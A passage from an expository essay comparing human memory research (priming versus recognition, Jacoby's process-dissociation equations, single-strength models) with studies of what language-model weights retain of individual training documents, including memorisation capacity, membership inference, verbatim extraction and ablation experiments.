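The final test on the Friday provided the most informative comparison. Priming for the words studied that day was 30 points when all the studied words in the test came from that day's list, but 17 points on a test given shortly afterwards that mixed in words from the whole week. Hardly any time had passed, so the drop probably came from the change in the test list. If studying a word just made its logogen easier to trigger, the other words on the test should make little difference.

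Jacoby also pointed out that people have read most common words thousands of times. If each reading left a lasting effect with no details attached, every word would already be fully primed, and one more reading in a laboratory would make no difference.

The experiments are weaker evidence for a shared record than they first appear. Only one of the four also tested recognition. In that experiment, changing the room, the computer and the experimenter between study and test made little difference to either measure. For the mix of words and the delay, Jacoby relied on similarities between his results and other people's studies of recognition. The similar effects of delay could also arise if two separate memory systems both weakened over time. And his theory can fit almost any result, because it can attribute agreement between two tests to cues that reached the same parts of the record, and disagreement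 to cues that reached different parts.

Tulving and Schacter argued instead for a separate "perceptual representation system", which stores the forms of words and objects but not their meanings. Amnesic patients often show as much priming as healthy people, and three-year-olds can show as much as college students despite their poorer recognition. Some patients with brain damage can read irregular words like "cough" aloud without understanding them. The usual pronunciation rules don't work for "cough", so these patients must still have access to the word's stored form.

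They also relied on the finding that people show as much priming for words they fail to recognise as for words they recognise. If both tests used the same memory, success on one should predict success on the other. But another of their results undermines this argument. People studied words such as "mosquito" and then completed fragments of them twice. The correlation between success on the first fragment and success on the second was about 0.90 when the two fragments of a word were identical, but zero when they shared few letters.

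Both of those tests measure priming, and Tulving and Schacter assigned both to the same system. They concluded that the system has no single central record of each word, only many separate representations accessible through particular cues. That may be right, but it means that two tests of one system can be completely independent, so independence between priming and recognition is poor evidence that they belong to different systems. Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork also object that taking the first test changes the person's memory before the second.

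The evidence from amnesic patients and from patients who read without understanding favours Tulving and Schacter's theory, but Jacoby's theory better explains why the rest of the test list matters.

### Jacoby's equations

Neither test measures only one process. Someone trying to read a flashed word may think back to the study list, and someone taking a recognition test may rely on fluency. Moscovitch (1994) accepted that no memory test is pure but argued that some depend mainly on specialised modules. In *A Process Dissociation Framework* (1991), Jacoby tried to estimate the influence of each process from a single kind of test by comparing a condition in which the two work together with one in which they conflict.

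Suppose people read one list of words and then hear another. In the inclusion condition, they should accept any word from either list. In the exclusion condition, they should accept only the words they heard, and reject the words they read. The researcher looks at how often they accept the words they read. Let R be the probability that a person recollects reading the word, and A the probability that the word feels familiar enough to accept without recollection. Jacoby called this second influence automatic. Then

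inclusion = R + A(1 − R)

exclusion = A(1 − R)

In the inclusion condition, a person accepts the word if they recollect reading it, or if recollection fails and it feels familiar. In the exclusion condition, recollection tells them to reject it, so they accept it by mistake only if it feels familiar and they do not recollect where they met it. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

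R = inclusion − exclusion

A = exclusion / (1 − R)

If people accept 60% of these words under inclusion and 24% under exclusion, R is 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36, and A is 0.24 / 0.64 = 0.375. A is higher than the exclusion score because familiarity can cause a mistake only in the 64% of cases where recollection fails.

The equations assume that recollection works equally well under both sets of instructions and that it is independent of familiarity, meaning that a word is just as likely to feel familiar whether or not the person recollects it. Steve Joordens and Philip Merikle challenged the independence assumption in 1993. They suggested that recollected words might always be familiar too, in which case A would be the whole inclusion score, 0.60. If recollection and familiarity never occurred together, A would be 0.24. R is 0.36 in every case, so the estimate of recollection is much safer than the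 estimate of familiarity.

Tim Curran and Douglas Hintzman objected in 1995 that some words are both easier to recollect and more familiar than others. Suppose that R and A are both 0.6 for half the words and both 0.2 for the other half, so that each averages 0.40. The inclusion scores for the two halves are 0.84 and 0.36, which average 0.60, and the exclusion scores are 0.24 and 0.16, which average 0.20. From these averages, the equations give the correct R of 0.40 but underestimate A as 0.33, even though recollection and familiarity are independent for each word.

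Curran and Hintzman found signs of this problem in experiments where people completed word stems. Longer study raised the estimate of R but lowered the estimate of A, and it is hard to see why more study would make a word less familiar. Jacoby and his colleagues replied that the assumption fails when people do the task in the wrong way, by first thinking of any word that fits and then checking whether they recognise it. This defence is reasonable, but it means researchers have to check how people are doing the task before they can trust the estimates.

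Yonelinas (2001) compared three ways of measuring recollection and familiarity and found that they largely agreed. This is encouraging, although methods that all assume independence could share any errors that assumption causes. The estimates also fit one of the 1981 results. In *An Investigation of Automatic and Recollective Memory in Phonological Association*, a master's thesis on memory for rhyming words, Cornell (2001) found that presenting words three times instead of once raised the estimates of both recollection and automatic memory.

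### Models with a single memory strength

Other researchers have asked whether a single memory system could produce the difference between recognition and priming. In *Neuropsychological Dissociations Between Priming and Recognition* (2003), Annette Kinder and David Shanks simulated this difference with one neural network. They represented amnesia as slower learning, which harmed the network's recognition much more than its priming. They also simulated a patient with the opposite pattern, poor visual priming but good recognition, by impairing the network's visual processing without adding a second memory system.

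Christopher Berry, Shanks and Richard Henson proposed a simpler model in 2008. Each word has a single memory strength, f, and studying the word raises it on average. The same f enters both tests:

evidence for recognition = f + noise

identification time = b − s × f + noise

Here b is the time a person would need for a word with no memory strength, and s is how much each unit of strength shortens that time. A person says they recognise the word if the evidence passes a threshold. The noise is random and separate for each test, and usually greater for identification.

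Suppose, with invented numbers, that attending to meaning raises f by one unit and that s is 1. If the standard deviation is 2 for recognition evidence and 10 for identification times, the improvement is half a standard deviation in recognition but only a tenth in identification. A small experiment would probably detect the change in recognition and miss the one in identification, and the researchers might report that attending to meaning affects only one kind of memory. The model also explains priming for unrecognised words, because noise can push a studied word below the threshold for recognition even though its strength is high enough to speed up identification.

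The model has trouble explaining the "hot" and "cold" experiment. If coming up with a word gives it more strength than reading it, students should also identify it more easily, but they identified the words they had read more easily. A defender could say that the two tests draw on different features of the memory, since the students who came up with "cold" never saw it printed. That explanation would keep a single store but give up the single strength, and it would closely resemble Jacoby's theory. The reversed association rules out a single strength that determines performance on both tests, but it doesn't rule out a single store.

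Defenders of two systems also point to E.P., a man with profound amnesia after a brain infection. Stephan Hamann and Larry Squire reported in 1997 that his priming was normal although his recognition was no better than chance. If his recognition was at chance because studying a word added nothing to its strength, he should have shown no priming either. E.P. is also a problem for Jacoby and Dallas's idea that people use fluency to recognise words, because he had the fluency but it apparently didn't help him recognise them.

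Berry, Shanks and two colleagues tested other people with amnesia in 2014, using pictures that started as fragments and gradually became complete. The patients had weaker priming and recognition than healthy people. They also identified pictures sooner if they judged them to be old, even when the pictures were new. The single-strength model had predicted both findings, and it fitted the data better than two models with separate systems. But these patients could recognise some of what they had seen, so the study does not explain how E.P. could have normal priming with no detectable recognition.

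## What a model's weights keep of single documents

Researchers can give a language model much the same memory tests that psychologists give to people. The results show whether its weights hold only general knowledge or also traces of particular texts.

### Orhan's recognition and recall tests

Orhan (2023) based the tests in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* on an experiment the psychologist Roger Shepard published in 1967. Orhan collected about 6,000 sentences from blog posts that were too recent to be in the models' training data. He trained each model on 600 of them and kept another 600 as foils, the unseen sentences in a recognition test. He tested 19 models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights).

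In each recognition trial, Orhan compared the model's loss on a studied sentence with its loss on a foil, and counted the trial as correct if the studied sentence had the lower loss. Guessing would be right half the time. After a single exposure, almost all the models scored correctly on nearly every trial, better than Shepard's human subjects. They also did very well when the foil was a paraphrase of the studied sentence, or the same sentence with "duty" in place of "obligation". The weights had therefore kept something about the exact wording as well as the gist.

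To test recall, Orhan gave a model the first half of a studied sentence and let it produce the rest. After one exposure, the completions were far from perfect. The best models did very well after two exposures, and most were nearly perfect after three.

He then took a 6-billion-parameter model that had seen the sentences three times and trained it further on sentences from news stories. Recall fell steeply within about ten weight updates and more slowly after that, but was still above chance after 100,000. Recognition held up much better, and the difference was clearest for strings of random words. After about ten updates, the model could no longer complete the random strings it had seen, but its loss on them was still lower than on new ones.

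The same weights can therefore pass one test of memory and fail another. Someone who ran only the completion test would have concluded that the random strings were gone. But these results don't require two memory systems, because recall is a harder test than recognition. To complete a sentence exactly, the model has to rank the right token above all others at every step, whereas a slight drop in loss across the whole sentence is enough for recognition. If a single memory trace gradually weakened, the model would fail the recall test first.

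In Jacoby and Dallas's terms, Orhan's recognition test measures fluency rather than recollection. The experimenter compares two losses instead of asking the model whether it has seen the sentence before, and a loss can be low for reasons other than a past encounter. In one experiment, the models were trained on strings of random words, and the foils were ordinary sentences. After a single pass, the loss on the strings was lower than the loss on the ordinary sentences. But the loss on ordinary sentences had also gone up, so the models may partly have learned to predict random words in general. The test that used new random strings as foils avoids this problem.

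The near-perfect scores also depended on favourable conditions. Orhan picked the training settings that gave the best memory and presented the 600 sentences in a short burst, not scattered among trillions of tokens.

### Separating a text's own trace from general knowledge

A model can predict a text well without having seen it, so researchers have to subtract whatever general knowledge would let it predict. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, did this with a measure partly inspired by Tulving. They wanted models to acquire semantic memory but avoid episodic memory, which they described as memory for the specific contents of individual events. For a training document x, they defined

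mem(x) = accuracy on x when trained with x − accuracy on x when trained without x

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in the document that a model predicts correctly from the text before them. If models trained on a document get 90% of its tokens right and models trained without it get 30%, the score is 0.60. If the second group instead gets 88% right, the score is only 0.02.

Training involves random choices that can change the results more than one document does, so comparing one model trained with a document to one trained without it would not work. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 400 models for each of three datasets. Each model was trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so any given document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from that of the other 300. The same 400 models could supply a score for every document.

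An old announcement about job discrimination against Jews, printed entirely in capital letters, scored 0.65. A news story about a Texas school that suspended a student scored 0.28. A notice about stock options scored 0.04, because the same website had published many others that differed in little more than the company, the dates and the prices.

This measure depends on how rare a document's contents are in the training data, not on whether they concern an event, so it doesn't sort documents into Tulving's two categories. A recipe for pork and noodle soup scored 0.58, though a recipe is general knowledge. A famous event would probably score low if hundreds of newspapers had printed the same report of it. A high score is still good evidence that the model encountered a particular document, because it means the document changed the weights in a way that no other document made up for. "Encountered"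 is meant loosely here, since these models went through their training data 60 times.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a text's trace in bits. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it, and the number of bits needed is

bits = −log₂(p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the whole text. This is the loss again, added up over the tokens and expressed in a different unit. To allow for general knowledge, Morris and colleagues used a second model, the reference, which had learned from much more data of the same kind. The formula is

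unintended memorisation = bits needed with the reference − bits needed with both models

An encoder with access to both models uses whichever gives the shorter code. If a text takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the model under study, the model under study has memorised 50 bits. If the text takes 220 bits with the model under study, that model has memorised nothing by this measure. Anything else it holds about the text counts as generalisation. One example is a training text that gives the value of 2 to the power of 100. A model that can do arithmetic may produce the number without having kept anything from that text.

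### How much room there is

To measure how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token took 11 bits and each sequence 704. The models memorised small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the total amount memorised stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.9 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. Beyond that limit, adding more random data spread the same number of bits over more sequences.

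Real text has patterns that carry over from one document to another, and models trained on it behaved differently. They memorised individual texts until the data exceeded their capacity, then memorised less as their predictions of new text began to improve. Morris and colleagues mention one theory, that a model without room for every text separately has to use the same information for several texts, which produces generalisation. If that is right, general knowledge and traces of single documents compete for the same weights instead of having separate stores.

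Their paper mentions a model with 8 billion parameters whose developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits

and the average available for each token of training text would be

28.8 billion ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.002 bits

A document of 1,000 tokens would get about 2 bits, which is enough to pick one option out of four. This estimate extrapolates from a capacity figure for models with at most 20 million parameters. It is also high, because it assumes that none of the capacity goes to general knowledge.

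But the model can keep much more than the average of any one text. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens, and reproducing it word for word takes 3 bits per token on top of the model's general knowledge. The novel would take up 300,000 bits, about one part in 96,000 of the model's capacity. A thousand such novels would take up about 1%. The model could hold all of them verbatim and still keep almost nothing specific to most of its training documents.

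### Membership inference as a recognition test

Membership inference means testing whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest method is close to Orhan's. The tester measures the model's loss on the text and answers "yes" if the loss is low enough. Morris and colleagues used a model's capacity and the amount of its training data to predict how well this method should work. By their formula, it should do no better than chance on models trained on a hundred or more tokens per parameter, and the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on almost 1,900 per parameter.

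A better method uses reference models to account for how predictable the text is anyway. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried one of the strongest versions, which compares the model under test with 128 others trained on different samples of the data. They trained over 4,000 models, the largest with about a billion parameters.

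The reported measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen new one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. When the models were trained for one pass over a suitable amount of data, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7. One model reached 0.80 after ten passes.

Some earlier studies had reported an AUC of about 0.8 for existing language models, but their new texts dated from after the models' training and differed from the training texts in topic and style. A recognition test would have a similar flaw if it printed all the studied words in black and all the new words in red. Debeshee Das and colleagues showed that simple classifiers could do better than the published methods on such collections without using the model.

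Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) avoided this flaw with a randomised experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data and the order in which the model received them. They paired documents matched by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to include. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training, replacing a small part of the data with the chosen documents, and compared the result with the institute's own model, which had received the same data apart from these replacements.

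The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which neither document had been in the earlier training data and the included one appeared once. Including a document lowered its loss by an average of 0.022 per token relative to the twin, after adjusting for any change in its partner's loss. In 85% of pairs, the loss fell more for the included document than for its partner. A single exposure among billions of tokens therefore has a measurable effect.

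Documents from the final stage of training also seem to take up far more than an equal share of the model's capacity. Their trace, a drop of 0.022, is about 0.03 bits per token. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model's total capacity comes to only about 0.001 bits for each of its 4 trillion training tokens.

Still, the trace is rarely enough to identify a document. The loss alone, which is essentially Orhan's test, gave an AUC of 0.52, and comparison with the twin raised it to 0.77. When Banaei and colleagues set the threshold to wrongly flag only 1% of new documents, the test caught 3.8% of those in the training data. If 200 of 100,000 documents were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 1,000.

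Setting a separate threshold for each type of document helped. The test then caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, which are short and often formulaic, but under 6% of scientific papers from the arXiv repository. Also adjusting for random variation within each document raised the overall rate to 31%. Outsiders don't have a perfect twin, so Banaei and colleagues also tried a model that the institute had trained on the original data in a different order. The AUC was almost as high, but the test with separate thresholds caught only about 8% of the included documents.

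Repetition made more difference. For arXiv papers, Banaei and colleagues varied the number of copies in the training data:

| Copies in training | Average drop in loss per token | Included papers caught, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The detection rates for repeated papers are rough because each level had only about 100 pairs. The drop in loss grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32.

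Testing many documents together works much better than testing one. When documents from a collection are paired with matched documents that were certainly not in the training data, 13 pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model learned from the collection. A tester can therefore show that a model was trained on someone's archive without being able to show that it was trained on any particular item in it.

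The matching is essential because the loss also fell on documents the model had never seen. Most of the inserted text came from arXiv papers, and the loss on arXiv papers left out of training fell by 0.042 per token. Including a paper in training lowered its loss by only a further 0.023. Learning about a kind of document can therefore be mistaken for memory of a particular one. When the researchers compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

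These results are about pretraining and its final stage, where any one document is a tiny part of the data. Developers fine-tune models on much less data, and *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that membership inference is much more effective in fine-tuning.

### Reproducing a text word for word

Some texts leave far more than a slight drop in loss. In 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models and measured how much of a book each one reproduced in long, nearly exact passages (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). The highest figures for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were 96% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70% for xAI's Grok 3 and 4% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

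The researchers used different settings for each model, so those figures can't be used to rank the models. They are not typical of books either. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that earlier work had found were heavily memorised by an open model. Even so, most of their experiments produced 10% of the book or less.

A low figure may also be poor evidence of what the weights store. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% partly reflects its safeguards. As with Orhan's recall test, a model's failure to produce a text does not show that the text is gone from its weights.

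With open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can calculate the probability that a model will reproduce a passage without waiting for it to do so. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) applies this to models from Meta's Llama family. About 1% of passages from *The Great Gatsby* could be extracted word for word from the smallest of three models, and 21% from the largest. All three had memorised much less of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*.

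Exact matching also misses some of what the models hold. In one case, a model had no measurable chance of reproducing a passage word for word, but an 86% chance of reproducing it with a few small changes.

Neither recognition nor reproduction is a reliable measure of the other. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their membership test most strongly identified as one model's training data. Of these, 713 were training texts, but they could not extract any of them with meaningful probability. Even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

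Models are more likely to reproduce a text that occurs many times in their training data. But Zhang and colleagues found that, among documents with near-duplicates, those with more of them tended to score lower on counterfactual memorisation (a correlation of −0.39). If the data contain hundreds of copies of a passage, removing one hardly affects the model's predictions.

In a patient, a change that improved one memory score and lowered another might suggest two memory systems. Here, both scores concern the same weights. They move in opposite directions because one measures how well a model has learned the words and the other measures how much that learning depends on a single copy of them.

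Verbatim reproduction is a poor sign of episodic memory. Many people can recite a nursery rhyme without remembering any occasion when they heard it. A model that reproduces a chapter of *The Great Gatsby* may have learned it from many copies and quotations, and we can't tell which ones from the words alone.

### Do the weights record when a model met a text?

A tester might be able to date a document by the strength of its trace if traces simply faded with time. Hayes and colleagues found that texts from late in training were usually easier to recognise, but Banaei and colleagues show why this method won't always work. They measured the traces of their documents at 24 points during training and found that each trace was strongest soon after the model was trained on the document, and then faded.

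Training programs usually make smaller changes to the weights as training goes on, so documents from the first sixth of the run left a bigger initial trace than those from the last sixth or so. The early documents initially lowered the loss by 0.084 per token, and about 21% of that drop remained at the end of training. The later documents initially lowered it by 0.022, and 82% of that remained. Both drops ended up at about 0.018, so the size of the trace at the end gave almost no indication of when in the run a document appeared.

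Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, examined a model's activations, the temporary values it computes while processing text, rather than its losses. They gave 16,000 historical figures invented names so that the model could not use what it already knew about them. They divided the figures into six groups and fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on facts about each group in turn.

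Afterwards the researchers asked the model new questions about the figures and averaged the activations for each group. The six averages lined up along one direction in the order of training. A simple classifier could tell names in the first group from names in the sixth more than 90% of the time, even for names it had not been trained on. It did worse on neighbouring groups.

The researchers trained another model on two groups, then fine-tuned it to report which group a name came from. It was right about 80% of the time for names left out of the fine-tuning. The model itself could therefore use this information, although there is no evidence that it does so in ordinary operation.

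The signal Krasheninnikov and colleagues found resembles an impression of recency more than a date. When they trained the model on an old group again, that group moved to the "most recent" end of the line, and training on a group for longer also pushed it in that direction. But recency doesn't fully describe the signal, because some of the original order survived 30 further passes through all six groups mixed together. By then the model had been trained on every group equally recently, and the classifier's accuracy had fallen to about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Differences in the model's confidence or in the size of the activations did not fully explain the effect, and its cause is still unknown.

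The signal was also much weaker for particular training texts than for names. In a separate experiment, the model was trained on every name in both of two stages, but with different questions in each. A classifier could identify the stage in which a particular question had appeared only about 60% of the time, and after mixed training it could not do so at all. This result matters most for the comparison with episodic memory, because the model held some information about when it had learned about a person but hardly any about when it had been trained on a given sentence. These findings come from fine-tuning small models on artificial data, so it remains an open question whether ordinary pretraining leaves a similar trace of training order.

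### Do they record the source?

Ordinary training does little to reward a model for connecting a fact with the document it came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to create this connection by adding an identifier to each document. They made 100,000 short documents about fictitious people, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on them, and then taught it to answer questions and name the document each answer came from. They used half of the documents for this second step and tested the model on the other half.

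When the identifier appeared after every sentence, the model named the right document for 47% of the questions it answered correctly. The figure was 40% when the identifiers were random numbers. Putting the identifier only at the end of each document worked only if the researchers also taught the model to recite the rest of the document before naming it. A single reading was not enough. The model went through the data ten times, and it got better at naming the source only when it saw each document with its sentences in several different orders.

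Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved on to real material, including Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, and used titles as the identifiers. Adding the title to the end of each document again gave weak results. They did better by generating many questions and answers that restated each document's facts and linked them to its title, which raised citation precision by up to 30 percentage points. Without such training, models often make up their sources. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which earlier models invented 86% or more of their references.

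Even a correct citation does not amount to remembering a source. For longer answers, Huang and colleagues checked whether the cited document supported the claim, but the model could have learned that claim elsewhere. In both studies, the identifier was also part of the training text, so the model learned that a fact goes with a title, much as someone can know that a line comes from *Hamlet* without remembering reading or seeing the play. By Tulving's definition, this is semantic memory, even though it is knowledge about a source.

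### The four tests applied to weights

If an encounter with a training document counts as an event, a model's weights pass the test of holding particular events, but the trace is usually too faint for anyone to identify the document from it. Weights also pass the single-exposure test. One exposure usually leaves only a small change in loss, although one of Orhan's models could complete some sentences perfectly after training on them once.

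A model's weights preserve the time and source of learning poorly. Researchers have recovered the rough order in which models learned material under special conditions, and models can cite documents if developers include the sources in the training text. Neither amounts to a record of when and where a given document appeared in training.

This combination is closer to priming than to episodic or semantic memory. The similarity is in what the tests can detect, and it doesn't mean that brains and language models store the traces in the same way.

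The removal test is harder to judge from these studies, since they compare models trained with and without a document rather than removing one from a finished model. They do suggest obstacles to removal. Zhang and colleagues found that one document can affect predictions on others. For example, training on a news agency's report about a book by Pope Benedict XVI improved the models' accuracy on an almost identical report from another website by 12 percentage points. Where near-duplicates exist, even a new model trained without the document would keep most of the text's trace. Removing memorised text from an existing model is also difficult because the same weights carry the model's general knowledge.

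## Attempts to separate memorised text and facts from general ability inside the model

Researchers have used ablation to look for a boundary in a language model's weights between what the model has memorised and what it can do. They damage a chosen part of the model, measure the effect, restore the weights and try again elsewhere, whereas neurologists can study only the injuries their patients happen to have. As with brain injuries, the interpretation depends on whether the dissociation is single or double. It also depends on which abilities the damage separates, because Tulving proposed a boundary between events and facts, not between facts and reasoning.

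### Switching off parts of a finished model

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) report a double dissociation in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 30 questions that called for a remembered fact, such as the capital of France, and 30 that called for reasoning. Some of the reasoning questions were puzzles that required working out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. The researchers found the parts of the network that responded more to one type of question and switched them off. Disabling the recall parts lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%, while disabling the reasoning parts lowered recall by 3% and reasoning by 14%. Switching off random parts of the same size lowered each by 2%.

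The scores cross, but with 30 questions of each type, a drop of 15% is only four or five questions. At least one of the reasoning questions is also doubtful, because a model could answer it from memory. It states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. Fartale and colleagues place recall in the early layers and reasoning in the later ones, but their list of consistently specialised layers assigns layers 1 and 2 to reasoning and 19 and 25 to recall.

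*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another double dissociation, in a larger Qwen model. When asked how heat-ageing affects a rubber band, the model without its "language neurons" got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. Without its "physical reasoning neurons", it wrote grammatically but reached the wrong conclusions. This is a single question chosen to illustrate the effect, so it provides little evidence of how reliable the effect is.

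Neither experiment tested memory for events, and a division between grammar and physics would fall entirely inside Tulving's semantic memory.

### Removing the flattest directions

A more thorough experiment comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for memorised material by using how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, without first listing the texts they wanted to remove.

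A "direction" here is a way of changing many weights at once, raising some and lowering others in fixed proportions. The loss is sharply curved in a direction if a small step that way raises it a lot, and flat if the step barely changes it. Earlier research had linked memorised texts to sharp curvature, because reciting a text exactly depends on precise weights and a small change to them can ruin it.

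Averaging over many texts reverses this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one text in 10,000 has a curvature of 100 along a certain direction and the others have zero. The average curvature along that direction is 0.01. If every text has a curvature of 1 along another direction, the average there is 1. So in the average, directions that matter for only one text look flat compared with those that many texts share.

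The method has four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. At each weight matrix (a grid of weights connecting one set of units to another), record the signals going in and the gradients, which show how a change in the matrix's output would affect the loss.
2. Find the main patterns in the incoming signals and the main patterns in the gradients. Each pairing of one with the other gives a direction in which the matrix can vary.
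3. Estimate the average curvature of each direction by multiplying the strengths of its two patterns.
4. Rewrite the matrix as a sum of these directions. Keep the most curved ones until they account for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

In symbols, if u and v are the gradient and input patterns, and λ and μ are their strengths, then

W = sum over all i and j of C(i,j) × u(i) v(j)ᵀ

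curvature of direction (i,j) ≈ λ(i) × μ(j)

where W is the original matrix and C(i,j) is how much of each direction it contains. If the strengths are 4 and 1 for the gradients and 3 and 1 for the inputs, the four directions have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first accounts for 60% of the total of 20, so the edit keeps that one and removes the other three.

Merullo and colleagues edited three late layers of OLMo 2 7B. They compared this with BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that is given a list of texts to forget and learns which weights to switch off. The scores are percentages.

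| Test | Before | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training text exactly | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Reciting historical quotations exactly | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| Trivia questions, answered from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia questions, with a Wikipedia article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| School maths problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

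The curvature edit almost eliminated recitation of memorised text. On a wider set of tests, the edited model scored 74–86% as high as the original on facts from memory and 66–74% as high on maths, but 93–99% as high on questions with the source supplied and 95–106% as high on logic. In one maths problem about sheep, it wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

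Removing the flat directions impaired the model's recall of facts as well as its recitation of memorised text, so the edit doesn't separate semantic from episodic memory as Tulving defined them. The loss was greatest for rare facts. Accuracy on who runs which company dropped by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed. The edit seems to remove content that appears in few texts, which includes both obscure facts and memorised passages. That doesn't obviously explain the drop in arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or that exact calculation may need specialised directions that other tasks seldom use.

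This is a single dissociation, since no edit destroyed logical reasoning and left recitation intact. Recitation may also be more fragile, because one wrong token spoils it. Fragility can't be the whole explanation, though, because the maths tests included two-digit sums, which are easier than many of the logic puzzles the edited model could still solve.

The two rows of trivia questions are more useful for testing the two-store picture. Deleting a log gives only half of a double dissociation. The other half needs a model that loses facts from its weights but can still read text it is given. The curvature edit comes close, since the model's score fell 13 points when it answered from memory and only 4 when the article was supplied. The edit's scores also cross with BalancedSubnet's, lower from memory and higher with the article, but the second difference is only 1.2 points, which is too small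 to rely on.

Even a clear result would have distinguished only between two places where a model can find an answer. Both rows test general knowledge, because the supplied articles came from Wikipedia.

BalancedSubnet's output suggests that it is not the better tool for removing recited text and keeping facts, though it first appears to be. When given a memorised passage, the edited model mostly produced nonsense, repeating "measure measure measure", so it may have learned to react to such passages instead of losing them. BalancedSubnet was much less effective on quotations that weren't on its list, and the edited model's score on another set of factual questions fell sharply.

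The curvature edit raised the model's average loss on ordinary text by about 0.18 per token. When the prompts started at slightly different points, the edited model could recite roughly twice as much text, 13.3 tokens instead of 6.6. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some of them back.

Their cleanest result comes from an image classifier. They gave random labels to 10% of its training pictures, so the model could learn those labels only by memorising each picture. The edit reduced the share of memorised labels that the model repeated from 82% to 3.5%. The edited model gave the true label for 67% of those pictures and was also better at classifying new ones. A random label contains information about only one picture, whereas a sentence in a document also contains grammar, common phrases and facts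 that other documents repeat.

### Why memorised text is hard to cut out

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tested whether it matters how much a memorised text resembles the rest of the training data. They trained models on 20,000 short children's stories, plus 100 more repeated 128 times each. In a second version, they added a string of random tokens to each repeated story. They then used two standard methods to find the neurons most responsible for the memorised material and switched those neurons off.

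Both methods damaged the model's general ability more when the memorised material was ordinary stories than when it was random strings. One of them removed the random strings very effectively but was less effective on the stories. During training, the losses on repeated and new stories fell together, so there was no separate memorisation phase.

Ghosal and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They consider a simplified network that could memorise a text either by reusing the features it already needs for general language or by using spare features that nothing else depends on. Text stored in spare features would be easy to remove later. But Ghosal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, gradient descent (the step-by-step method used in training) does not settle on that solution, because it tends towards solutions with small weights, which reuse the general features. The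 proof covers a two-layer linear network, so it gives a reason to expect entanglement in real models but does not measure how much there is.

This fits the mixed success of the curvature edit. Random labels have little in common with what an image classifier uses for ordinary classification. In a language model, rare facts and arithmetic apparently have more in common with memorised text, and the edit damages them too.

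Ghosal and colleagues tried to keep memorised text separate from general ability from the start of training by reserving some neurons for memorisation. Training on repeated stories changed only those neurons, and training on all other text changed only the rest. The model learned more slowly and ended up with a clearly higher loss on new stories, because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated ones.

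Removing the reserved neurons then made the model worse still, and the damage grew as training went on. Those neurons had been active whenever the model processed text, so the others had adjusted to their presence. Researchers may therefore be unable to remove neurons safely even when they know exactly which ones a text was allowed to change. For the same reason, losing an ability after an ablation doesn't prove that the ability was located in the removed part.

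### Neurons that only some texts use

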